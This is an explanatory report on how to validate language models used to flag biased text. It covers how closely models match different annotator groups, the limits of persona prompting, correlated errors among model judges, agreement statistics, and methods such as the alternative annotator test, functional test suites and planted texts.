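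Part of the gap comes from the number of labels per text. The hate-speech texts had about six labels each from white annotators but about one from Black annotators. An average of six answers is steadier than a single answer, so a model that matched both groups equally well would still correlate better with the white averages. If agreement within each group is about 0.4 (where 1 is perfect), a correlation of 0.38 with averages of six would shrink to about 0.27 with single answers. GPT-4's correlation of 0.37 with Black annotators therefore does not indicate a worse match, and the same effect could account for most of the gap on acceptable actions.

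Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, avoided this problem by comparing models with individual annotators. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets: the hate-speech texts above, Wikipedia comments, and the Reddit comments and workplace emails that Pei and Jurgens had collected. Three prompts per model produced about 75,000 labels in total. Brown and colleagues estimated that the probability of agreement with any gender, racial or educational group was between 0.46 and 0.55.

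Within each dataset, the three models mostly agreed more with the same groups, but those groups differed between datasets. Models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white annotators on the hate-speech texts. How much annotators disagreed about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than any demographic trait did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label text.

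That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Brown and colleagues treated all non-white annotators as one group, which can hide differences within the group that run in opposite directions. Agreement with individuals is also a weak test of whether a model labels like a group, because people agree with members of their own group only slightly more often than with outsiders. Even a model that labelled exactly like a typical white annotator would show only a small lean towards white annotators.

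*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared models with the full spread of each group's ratings, using the same Reddit comments and emails, along with tweets rated for intimacy. One comment mocked politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so comparing averages would treat them as identical.

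Their score measures how much of a model's probability would have to move, and how far, to reproduce the group's ratings:

similarity = 1 − (probability moved × steps moved) / 4.

A perfect match scores 1, and ratings at opposite ends of the five-point scale score 0. The men's and women's ratings of this comment score 0.75 against each other.

The ratings from the 23 models, all free to download and with up to 70 billion parameters, matched those of white and college-educated annotators best. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the average gap between how closely the models matched white and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the rating scale. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for the different numbers of annotators, but the models still matched white annotators more closely. The gap between men and women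 was less than 0.01.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with content-moderation annotators from several world regions. When the researchers profiled the models on three other datasets, the models came closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa. When they used the annotators' own dataset instead, the closest groups varied by model.

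On this evidence, an ordinary model's judgments slightly resemble those of white, college-educated annotators. Adding a model to a pool that lacks Black or African annotators won't supply their views.

### Telling a model to answer as someone else

In *persona prompting*, the instructions give the model an identity, such as "You are an annotator with gender FEMALE". Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, gave four models pairs of identities, such as Black and not Black. Switching between the identities in a pair changed between 2% and 12% of hate-speech labels, but the experiment didn't compare the models' labels with those of real annotators from each group.

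Mohammadi and colleagues tested personas on 692 of the tweets from their study of sexism. Each persona specified a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. A model answered six times for each tweet, to imitate six annotators, and the majority answer became the tweet's label. The table shows how often that label was correct.

| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
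|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Personas helped in only one of the eight comparisons. One percentage point is three or four tweets, so most of these differences could be chance. The test also appears to score every persona against the same majority label. A persona that reproduced a minority view would lose points, so the result is weak evidence on whether personas capture what particular groups think.

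Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the annotators' eight recorded traits on five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed more with people when the prompt included one to three traits. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is chance, when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Listing all eight traits never worked best. On offensiveness, including race improved agreement for two models, and no combination improved it for the other three. These gains are probably overstated, because eight traits allow 255 combinations and the best of them will often beat the plain prompt by luck.

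Occhipinti and colleagues checked whether a persona moves ratings by the right amount. The table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for all annotators, and how far the persona moved the ratings of instruction-trained models. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference among people | Change from the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
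| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The Black persona moved the ratings in the right direction but too far. It lowered the models' similarity score with Black annotators by 0.074, evidently because the models' ratings were already too high. For Black women the score fell by 0.087, the largest drop in the study.

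Personas brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's, but for a reason unrelated to the groups they represented. The models rated emails as less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and personas tended to raise the ratings. Only 5 of the 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. The better match therefore doesn't show that the personas reproduced each group's view.

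Versions of the same models without instruction training matched every group better when given a persona, so instruction training is a likely cause of the harm. Larger models did not respond better to personas than smaller ones. But neither of these 2026 studies tested a leading commercial model, which might do better.

### A group's average and its variety

A persona can get a group's average right and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 60% of a group's members would call each of 100 texts biased. A persona that always labels the same 60 texts biased and never the other 40 gives the right average. But an auditor who ran it many times would wrongly conclude that the group was unanimous about every text. The auditor would also clear 40 texts that most of the group considers biased.

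Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this loss of variety *flattening*. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States from 16 identity groups, collecting 100 written answers per group to each question. The models' answers varied less than people's on every question. 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, sorted into five categories, tended to cover only three. The researchers then raised GPT-4's *temperature*, a setting that makes its output more random, but its answers turned to gibberish before they became as varied in meaning as people's answers.

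Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours a group's most common answer. Later training may narrow the answers further. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability across ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (an even spread). Instruction-trained models averaged 0.27, and the versions without that training averaged 0.92. The less trained models don't solve the problem, because an even spread doesn't match the variety in human ratings either.

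Wang and colleagues also tested for *misportrayal*, in which a persona's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. They found it for several groups on questions about identity and politics. GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, linked its opinion on immigration to not fully seeing "the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues argue that web text rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people more from what others write about them than from their own writing.

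Wang and colleagues also tested two tasks similar to labelling, judging whether posts were toxic and rewriting text in a positive way. They found flattening but no misportrayal on these tasks. The toxicity task used only three posts, so the result offers limited reassurance that models would avoid misportrayal when flagging biased text.

### What a vote among models is worth

A vote improves on a single model only to the extent that the models make different errors. To measure this, score each of *n* models 1 when its label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that each model's score has variance *v*, and that the scores of any two models correlate at *r*. Adding the scores gives *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

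variance = (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *k* independent models, the variance would be *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the number of independent models that would provide an equally precise average:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of models is *n* if their correlation, *r*, is 0, and one if *r* is 1. For any *r* above 0, it approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows, so at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

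*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated *r* by having models choose the better of two chatbot answers and comparing each choice with a trusted one. The main set's ten judges were five small open models, each run with two prompts. Their errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

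Ignoring the correlation can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of answers became statistically significant only because of that choice. An auditor who has ten models label 100 texts gets 1,000 votes but still has a sample of only 100 texts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors in a much larger collection of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

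In a third test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the models again differed from the human ratings in correlated ways. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings themselves, because one unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Suppose three flagging models each miss 150 of the 500 biased texts in the invented corpus. If the misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 108 texts. Now suppose 100 texts use coded language that none of the models recognises, and each model misses 50 of the other 400 at random. The misses then correlate at 0.58, close to the figure for the three leading models, and the vote misses about 117. With eleven such models, a vote would miss about 39 texts if the misses were independent, but still about 100 if the models all missed the coded texts, because adding votes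 corrects only the random misses.

### What mixing models gains

Combining strong and weak models reduced the correlation between their errors more than combining models from different companies did. On RewardBench, the dataset behind the figures above, errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as errors of three Gemini models with each other (0.40). Errors of a leading model and a small open model correlated at only 0.07. The table also includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety.

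| Judges | Effective number, RewardBench | Vote correct, RewardBench | Effective number, PKU-SafeRLHF | Vote correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain. On RewardBench, the three models with the lowest effective number gave the most accurate vote, since a few accurate models can be right more often than many varied but weaker ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the leading models had little advantage, adding the small models raised the accuracy of the six-model vote by four points. That is 12 of 300 comparisons, so the gain is uncertain.

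Models of a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, on tasks that included grading essays and chatbot replies. Where Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' answers matched Jev's, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the thresholds for uncertainty were chosen in hindsight.

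These tests used preferences, multiple-choice questions and grading, so applying their results to bias labels is an inference, but evidence from bias labelling makes it plausible. The three models that Brown and colleagues tested came from different companies but mostly leaned towards the same groups within a dataset. Nearly all of Törnberg's 19 models lowered their ratings for the same dialect. A vote among such models would lean the same way. For bias labels, *r* could still be higher or lower than in these tests, and an auditor would have to estimate it from texts with trusted labels. If those labels come from a narrow pool of annotators, a biased text that the annotators and all the models miss won't count as an error.

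### What still has to come from people

None of the three proposals can show what a missing group thinks without labels from that group. An auditor who wants to know whether a persona labels like trans annotators needs trans annotators to label some of the same texts. In the offensiveness test, the Black persona shifted the model's ratings in a plausible direction, and only a comparison with real ratings from Black annotators showed that it had made the model match them less closely. Models also can't supply knowledge that their training data lacked, such as the meaning of a code word that a community has only recently begun to hear as an insult.

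Another objection to using personas is that even an accurate imitation leaves the people it imitates without a say in what counts as bias against them. Wang and colleagues compare personas with older studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind participants.

Wang and colleagues accept model answers as a supplement, for example in a pilot study or where the material would distress participants. An auditor could use personas to find unclear instructions before annotators read any abuse. The auditor could also send the texts on which varied models disagree to the few available members of a group. Those annotators would also need a random sample of the remaining texts, because they would otherwise never see a text that every model passes.

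## Testing a flagging model against people and against known answers

Auditors usually test a flagging model by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of texts, then reporting one number for how well the two match. That number can look good even when the model misses a third of the biased texts, so it matters how auditors calculate it and what other tests they run.

### Agreement beyond chance

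In the invented corpus, the flagging model's labels agree with the truth on 94% of texts. Most of that agreement would also arise by chance, because the model and the truth both class nearly every text as unbiased. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two sets of labels would match if each kept its own share of "biased" labels but distributed them at random. The model labels 8.25% of texts biased, and 5% truly are. By chance, the two sets would agree on "biased" for 0.0825 × 0.05 = 0.4% of texts and on "unbiased" for 0.9175 × 0.95 = 87.2%, a total of 87.6%. The observed agreement is 93.75%, so kappa is (0.9375 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

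*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, the same formula as the chance-corrected agreement in the DICES analysis. Alpha calculates the expected disagreement from all the labels pooled together. The model's labels and the true labels total 20,000, of which 1,325 are "biased", so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ 12.4% of the time. The model's label differs from the true label on 6.25% of texts, which gives an alpha of 0.49. Kappa compares two labellers, while alpha also works for a whole group of annotators, for texts that some annotators skipped, and for rating scales.

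Neither statistic shows what kind of errors a model makes. Suppose a second model flags only 200 texts, 180 of them correctly. It misses 320 of the 500 biased texts, or 64%, but its kappa is also 0.50. A platform that deletes flagged posts automatically might prefer this model because 90% of its flags are right. Someone who wants to find most of the biased texts in a corpus would prefer the first model.

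Kappa also depends on how common biased text is in the sample. A model with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a kappa of 0.65 if half the texts are biased and 0.20 if 1% are. A kappa from a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't apply to ordinary web text, and auditors should report the two error rates with it.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. This is a likelier cause of the gap than the paper's explanation, the benchmark's balanced labels, because balanced labels lower chance agreement and so bring kappa closer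 to raw agreement.

### How little a small sample says about recall

A random sample of 100 texts from the invented corpus contains about five biased ones. If the model flags four of the five, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. A model with a true recall of 70% would flag all five in about one sample in six, and two or fewer about as often.

An auditor needs roughly 80 biased texts to measure recall to within about ten points, and finding them means reading about 1,600 randomly chosen texts. Estimating recall that precisely for each of nine target characteristics would take 720 biased texts, more than the corpus contains. Labelling the flagged texts and a sample of the unflagged ones, as described earlier, takes less work.

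Another way to save labels is to choose the sample more carefully. In *Metric Match* (2026), Unell, Boneh and colleagues have several other language models score every text. The researchers then draw 20 random subsets and keep the one in which the tested model's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all texts. People label only that subset. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the error in estimated human–model agreement by 18.7% on average and needed about a third fewer human labels.

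The tests used numerical ratings, such as scores for summaries, rather than rare yes-or-no labels. The method also assumes that if a subset is typical of how the models agree with each other, it is typical of how they agree with people. If every model misses the same coded insults, the models will agree on those texts, and the method provides no way to check whether the subset contains enough of them.

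### OpenAI's check of its stereotype grader

OpenAI's study of chatbot fairness, described in the first section, included a check of this kind. When Eloundou and colleagues told the grader, GPT-4o, which group had received which answer, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and asked the grader to identify which answer a stereotype would assign to, say, a woman, or to reply that neither assignment would be a harmful stereotype.

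They also corrected for coincidence. Suppose a chatbot suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The study therefore used a net score:

net score = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

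To check the gender scores against human judgment, the researchers took prompts from public chat collections and chose 50 answer pairs that covered the full range of the grader's scores. Workers on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, rated the pairs under instructions similar to the grader's. The raters for the gender comparison were balanced by gender, and each racial comparison had equal numbers of raters from the two groups. The table compares the average human rating with the grader's.

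| What the raters judged | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–White stereotype | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotype | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotype | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The result for gender is good evidence for the grader. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.86 puts the true value between about 0.77 and 0.92, and the average human ratings were also similar in size to the grader's. The Hispanic–White result is much weaker. If that comparison used a similar number of pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6.

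The study's grader generally found less racial stereotyping than gender stereotyping. This may be because chatbots stereotype less by race, or because the grader is poor at recognising racial stereotypes.

The choice of pairs also limits the check. In ordinary chats, nearly all pairs score close to zero. A sample spread across the whole range of scores has a much larger share of extreme cases, which tends to raise the correlation. It also has relatively few of the pairs that the grader passed as harmless, and people might see stereotypes in some of those. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a language model may miss important biases that people would find. Having people rate a random sample of low-scoring pairs would show how often that happens.

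The paper reports that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially more often than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, where the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.85. It is not true for the Hispanic–White pairs, where Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure, and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.00. Some of this spread is probably chance, since seven graders rated a small set of pairs, but it is wide enough that a different grader could have led to a different conclusion about Hispanic users.

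The study also used the grader to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer afterwards. This comparison is less sensitive to the grader's errors than an absolute rate, because the ratio is still correct if the grader misses the same share of stereotypes at both stages. But the ratio would overstate the improvement if training mainly removed the stereotypes that a language model detects.

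A grader can also be compared with another company's model. Anthropic did this in its evaluation of political bias and found prompts on which GPT-5 apparently applied a different standard of even-handedness. Such a comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, and leading models share many errors.

### What two typical validations support

Most studies check the flagging model on a smaller scale. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues tested seven models for nine kinds of bias, including bias about caste and accent. On three of the seven tasks the models wrote free text, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether it contained a stereotype. Two of the authors labelled 150 of these answers. For stereotypes, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.79, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.87. When the judge labelled 200 answers a second time, its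 stereotype label stayed the same for 188 of them.

These results show that the judge applied the two researchers' idea of a stereotype fairly well, but not that members of the groups concerned would agree. The 150 answers cover nine kinds of bias, with about 17 for each, which is too few to tell whether the judge misses caste stereotypes in particular.

GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the seven models under test. It had the lowest stereotype score on all three tasks it judged, but on none of the four that the researchers scored by fixed rules. It may produce fewer stereotypes in free text, or it may judge its own writing leniently. Separate agreement figures for each tested model would help distinguish these explanations.

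*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models for bias against disabled people, using 234 everyday questions, each in a neutral version and in nine versions that mentioned a disability. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with human ratings (p = 0.001). A correlation of that size across hundreds of answers would have a far smaller p-value, so this one was probably calculated from only about ten data points, perhaps averages. Averages can match well even when the grades for single answers don't.

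The judge also graded only the relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity of the answers. The paper's conclusions about negative tone and stereotyping are based on two other automatic measures, which the comparison with people did not cover. An auditor can cite that comparison as evidence that the judge can grade answer quality, but not that it can detect prejudice.

### Systematic errors behind good scores

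A model can give consistent answers when rerun and still be biased. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times, with the two answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability above 0.95, yet both favoured an answer because of its position. Qwen chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, whereas a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time.

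A model that does well on one task may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 models on MT-Bench, where people had picked the answer they preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer was objectively correct. Neither benchmark tests social bias, so these rankings don't show which model would flag it best.

A model can label text accurately overall and still make errors that change a study's conclusion. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) repeated an earlier study of 2,459 YouTube replies to satirical and ordinary news videos. The earlier study, which used human coders, had found no clear link between satire and how rational the replies were. They had four language models label the same replies under five prompts. Most of these runs matched the human labels on 84% or 85% of replies. But every run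 showed more rational replies under satire, and for most runs the difference from the human result was statistically significant.

The runs tended to make errors on the same replies. If 20 runs had each made independent errors on 15% of replies, all 20 would have matched the human label on only about 4% of replies. All 20 actually matched it on about 20%, which suggests that some replies were easy. On the rest, the runs agreed with each other more than with the human coders.

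Choosing the best-scoring run would not have solved the problem, because for rationality, the runs with a higher F1 were further from the human result on satire. F1 reflects how many errors a model makes but not where they fall, which affects comparisons between groups. Stolwijk and colleagues therefore advise checking whether a study's final result depends on the chosen model. An auditor who compares bias against two groups should repeat the comparison with human labels and with several models, and report how much the result changes.

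This study used the human labels as its standard, so it can't show that the human coders were right about every reply. The models also date from 2024, and judging rationality is a different task from flagging bias.

### Comparing the model with one more annotator

Even a good human annotator won't match the majority label on every text. A model's F1 of 0.6 might therefore be poor on an easy task and as good as any person's on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether the model does about as well as another human annotator would. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts:

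1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
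4. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. In one, annotators judged chatbots' support for queer teenagers on ten aspects. All the models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four other aspects.

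The basic test is too easy to pass when one label is rare. Suppose three annotators label 100 texts from the invented corpus and all flag the same five as biased. A model that never flags anything matches them on the other 95, so it trails each annotator by only five points. That is within the ten-point allowance, and with 100 texts the result is statistically significant, so the test counts the model as beating all three annotators. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which an auditor of bias would need.

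*AltRA-Test*, the successor mentioned earlier, also works when different people label different texts. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and measures how far alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. The model that never flags would fail because the three annotators in the example agree perfectly, so any added disagreement exceeds the limit.

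With a standard reasoning prompt, the 18 models in that paper passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. None passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. On DICES-350, the chatbot conversations rated for safety, human alpha was only 0.20, and replacing one label lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models tested. The paper recommends using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass once human alpha falls below 0.1.

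### When more than one label is reasonable

Passing either test means a model fits the pool as a whole. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure. If most of the pool overlooks what a targeted group finds demeaning, the model with the perfect score overlooks it too. *AltRA-Test* found the same problem in a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators. Models that followed the larger group often passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

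The paper suggests two remedies. An auditor who knows the annotators' backgrounds can run the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from that group. Without that information, the auditor can use a stricter version that also fails a model for making the panel agree too much, because such a model would hide real differences of opinion.

The design of the labelling form also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when items have several correct ratings, how researchers collect the ratings, combine them and measure agreement can change both which judge model looks best and the results that model gives for the systems it evaluates.

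The form that annotators fill in can change which model scores better, even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose ten annotators read "She's very articulate for someone from there." Four think "biased" is the only reasonable label. The other six find both labels defensible but choose "not biased" if they can pick only one. On a form that allows one label, the majority answer is "not biased", so a model that flags the remark is marked wrong. If annotators can tick every label they find reasonable, all ten tick "biased" and only six tick "not biased", so the same model scores better than one that doesn't flag the remark.

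An auditor can let annotators tick both labels on at least part of the sample. This separates flags that no annotator accepts, which are clearly errors, from flags on texts where annotators accept both labels, which are matters of judgement.

### Test sentences with known answers

Some tests don't need annotators to vote because the writer of each text sets its label when writing it. HateCheck, published in 2021, is a *functional test suite*. It groups short sentences by the ability they test, such as recognising threats, detecting hate despite deliberate misspellings, or telling hate from counter-speech that quotes it. Many of the hateful sentences have harmless counterparts with similar wording.

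The results for each type of sentence can explain a high false alarm rate. If a model correctly flags the threats but also wrongly flags most of the counter-speech, it probably flags hateful phrases even when the writer rejects them. The auditor can then add an instruction about quoted hate and run the same sentences again.

Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a model labels all 20 sentences of one type correctly, its true error rate on similar sentences could still be about 15%. Real posts are also longer and often subtler than the test sentences. A model can have a high total score on HateCheck and still have gaps between target groups, as the swap tests on its matched sentences showed.

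A model may also have been trained on public test sentences, a risk that Calderon and colleagues raise about popular datasets in general. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new sentences of the same types and keeping them private. Translating the sentences is not enough to test a model in another language. SEAHateCheck's Indonesian annotators found that some English insults had no equivalent in Indonesian.

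*Planted texts* test the whole pipeline under working conditions. The auditor writes texts of a known kind in the style of the corpus, mixes them in, and counts how many the pipeline catches. If the auditor plants 40 remarks that use a neighbourhood's name to disparage its residents, and the model flags 18, its recall for such remarks is 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 60%. The auditor would learn far less about this blind spot from a random sample of 100 texts.

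Planted texts can also test reviewers. The auditor can put some of the 40 straight into the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject by mistake. Planting harmless texts as well lets the auditor count how many of those the reviewers wrongly confirm as biased. The auditor has to remove all the planted texts before calculating prevalence.

The 45% applies only to this kind of remark, written the way the auditor writes it. It doesn't measure recall across the whole corpus, which depends on how common each kind of bias is. The auditor also can't plant an insult that nobody on the team knows. Members of the targeted groups can suggest texts the team would not have thought of, but the team can find a kind of bias that nobody expected only by reading unflagged texts.

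### Routine swaps and rewordings

An auditor can repeat a swap test whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes. The pairs should differ in more than names, since Törnberg found much larger gaps for dialect than for names.

The auditor also has to count changes in both directions. Panda and colleagues' *AccessEval* reports how often an answer scored at least 5% lower when the question mentioned a disability. On one measure of tone, this happened for 51% of GPT-4o's answers. If the scores only varied at random, close to half the answers would score lower and about as many would score higher. The 51% means little without the share that improved, which Eloundou and colleagues' net score would have subtracted. *AccessEval* also reports a significant average difference for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about visual impairment. But a question about teaching a blind child requires more specialised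 knowledge than the neutral version, so we shouldn't necessarily expect equally good answers to both.

Swapping the order of the texts checks a judge's consistency without any human labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They counted how often the verdict changed with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change to make the ranking consistent, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were also inconsistent in about a third of pairs on complex tasks.

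An auditor could use the same method by asking a model which of two texts is more demeaning. Contradictory answers would show that the model has no stable standard. In the study, having the judge write its own criteria first reduced order effects by 16%. But consistent answers don't show that the standard is right, since a model that ranked texts by their number of swear words would also be consistent.

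Rewording the prompt tests whether a result depends on phrasing that should not matter. In the YouTube study, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 45% accurate with the original codebook and 84% accurate with a version that differed only in punctuation. The accuracy of the three larger models barely changed with the wording, but their estimates of how many replies were rational changed when the prompt used another research team's definition. Kotte's estimates of opposition to abortion also changed with the prompt. If a published rate of bias changes this much between reasonable prompts, the auditor should report the range. A narrow range is less informative, because the model may miss the same texts with every version of the prompt.

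### Which check finds which failure

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa or alpha against human labels | Agreement little better than chance | The kind of error, and bias that the annotators also overlook |
| Error rates for each target group | A group whose abuse the model often misses | Differences too small for the number of biased texts |
| Repeated runs | Labels that change at random | Errors that the model repeats every time |
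| Alternative annotator test | A model that fits the pool worse than another person would | The view of a minority in the pool, unless each group has its own test |
| Functional test suite | A specific weakness, such as flagging counter-speech | Weaknesses that nobody wrote a test for |
| Planted texts | A blind spot for a known kind of bias, and careless review | Unknown kinds of bias, and the overall recall |
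| Swap test | Labels that depend on a name, dialect or target group | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| Reworded prompts and other models | A result that depends on the wording or the model | Errors that all versions share |
| Final comparison repeated with human labels | Errors that change a study's conclusion | Errors in the human labels |
| Random sample of unflagged texts | Kinds of bias that nobody expected | Bias that the reviewers also fail to recognise |

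## Correcting results for labelling errors

An auditor who knows roughly how often a flagging model errs can often correct the published result without relabelling the whole corpus. Methods for doing this combine the model's labels for every text with human labels for a small sample. Their assumptions differ about the model's errors and about how people chose the sample.

### How label errors change conclusions

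In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn that labelling errors can bias a later statistical analysis even when the labels look accurate. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

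Researchers tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each model's labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. Conclusions picked at random would have been wrong 62% of the time.

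The 31% is an average of two error rates. Where the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the usual significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. They were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely, and a model could pass the alternative annotator test and still produce wrong conclusions.

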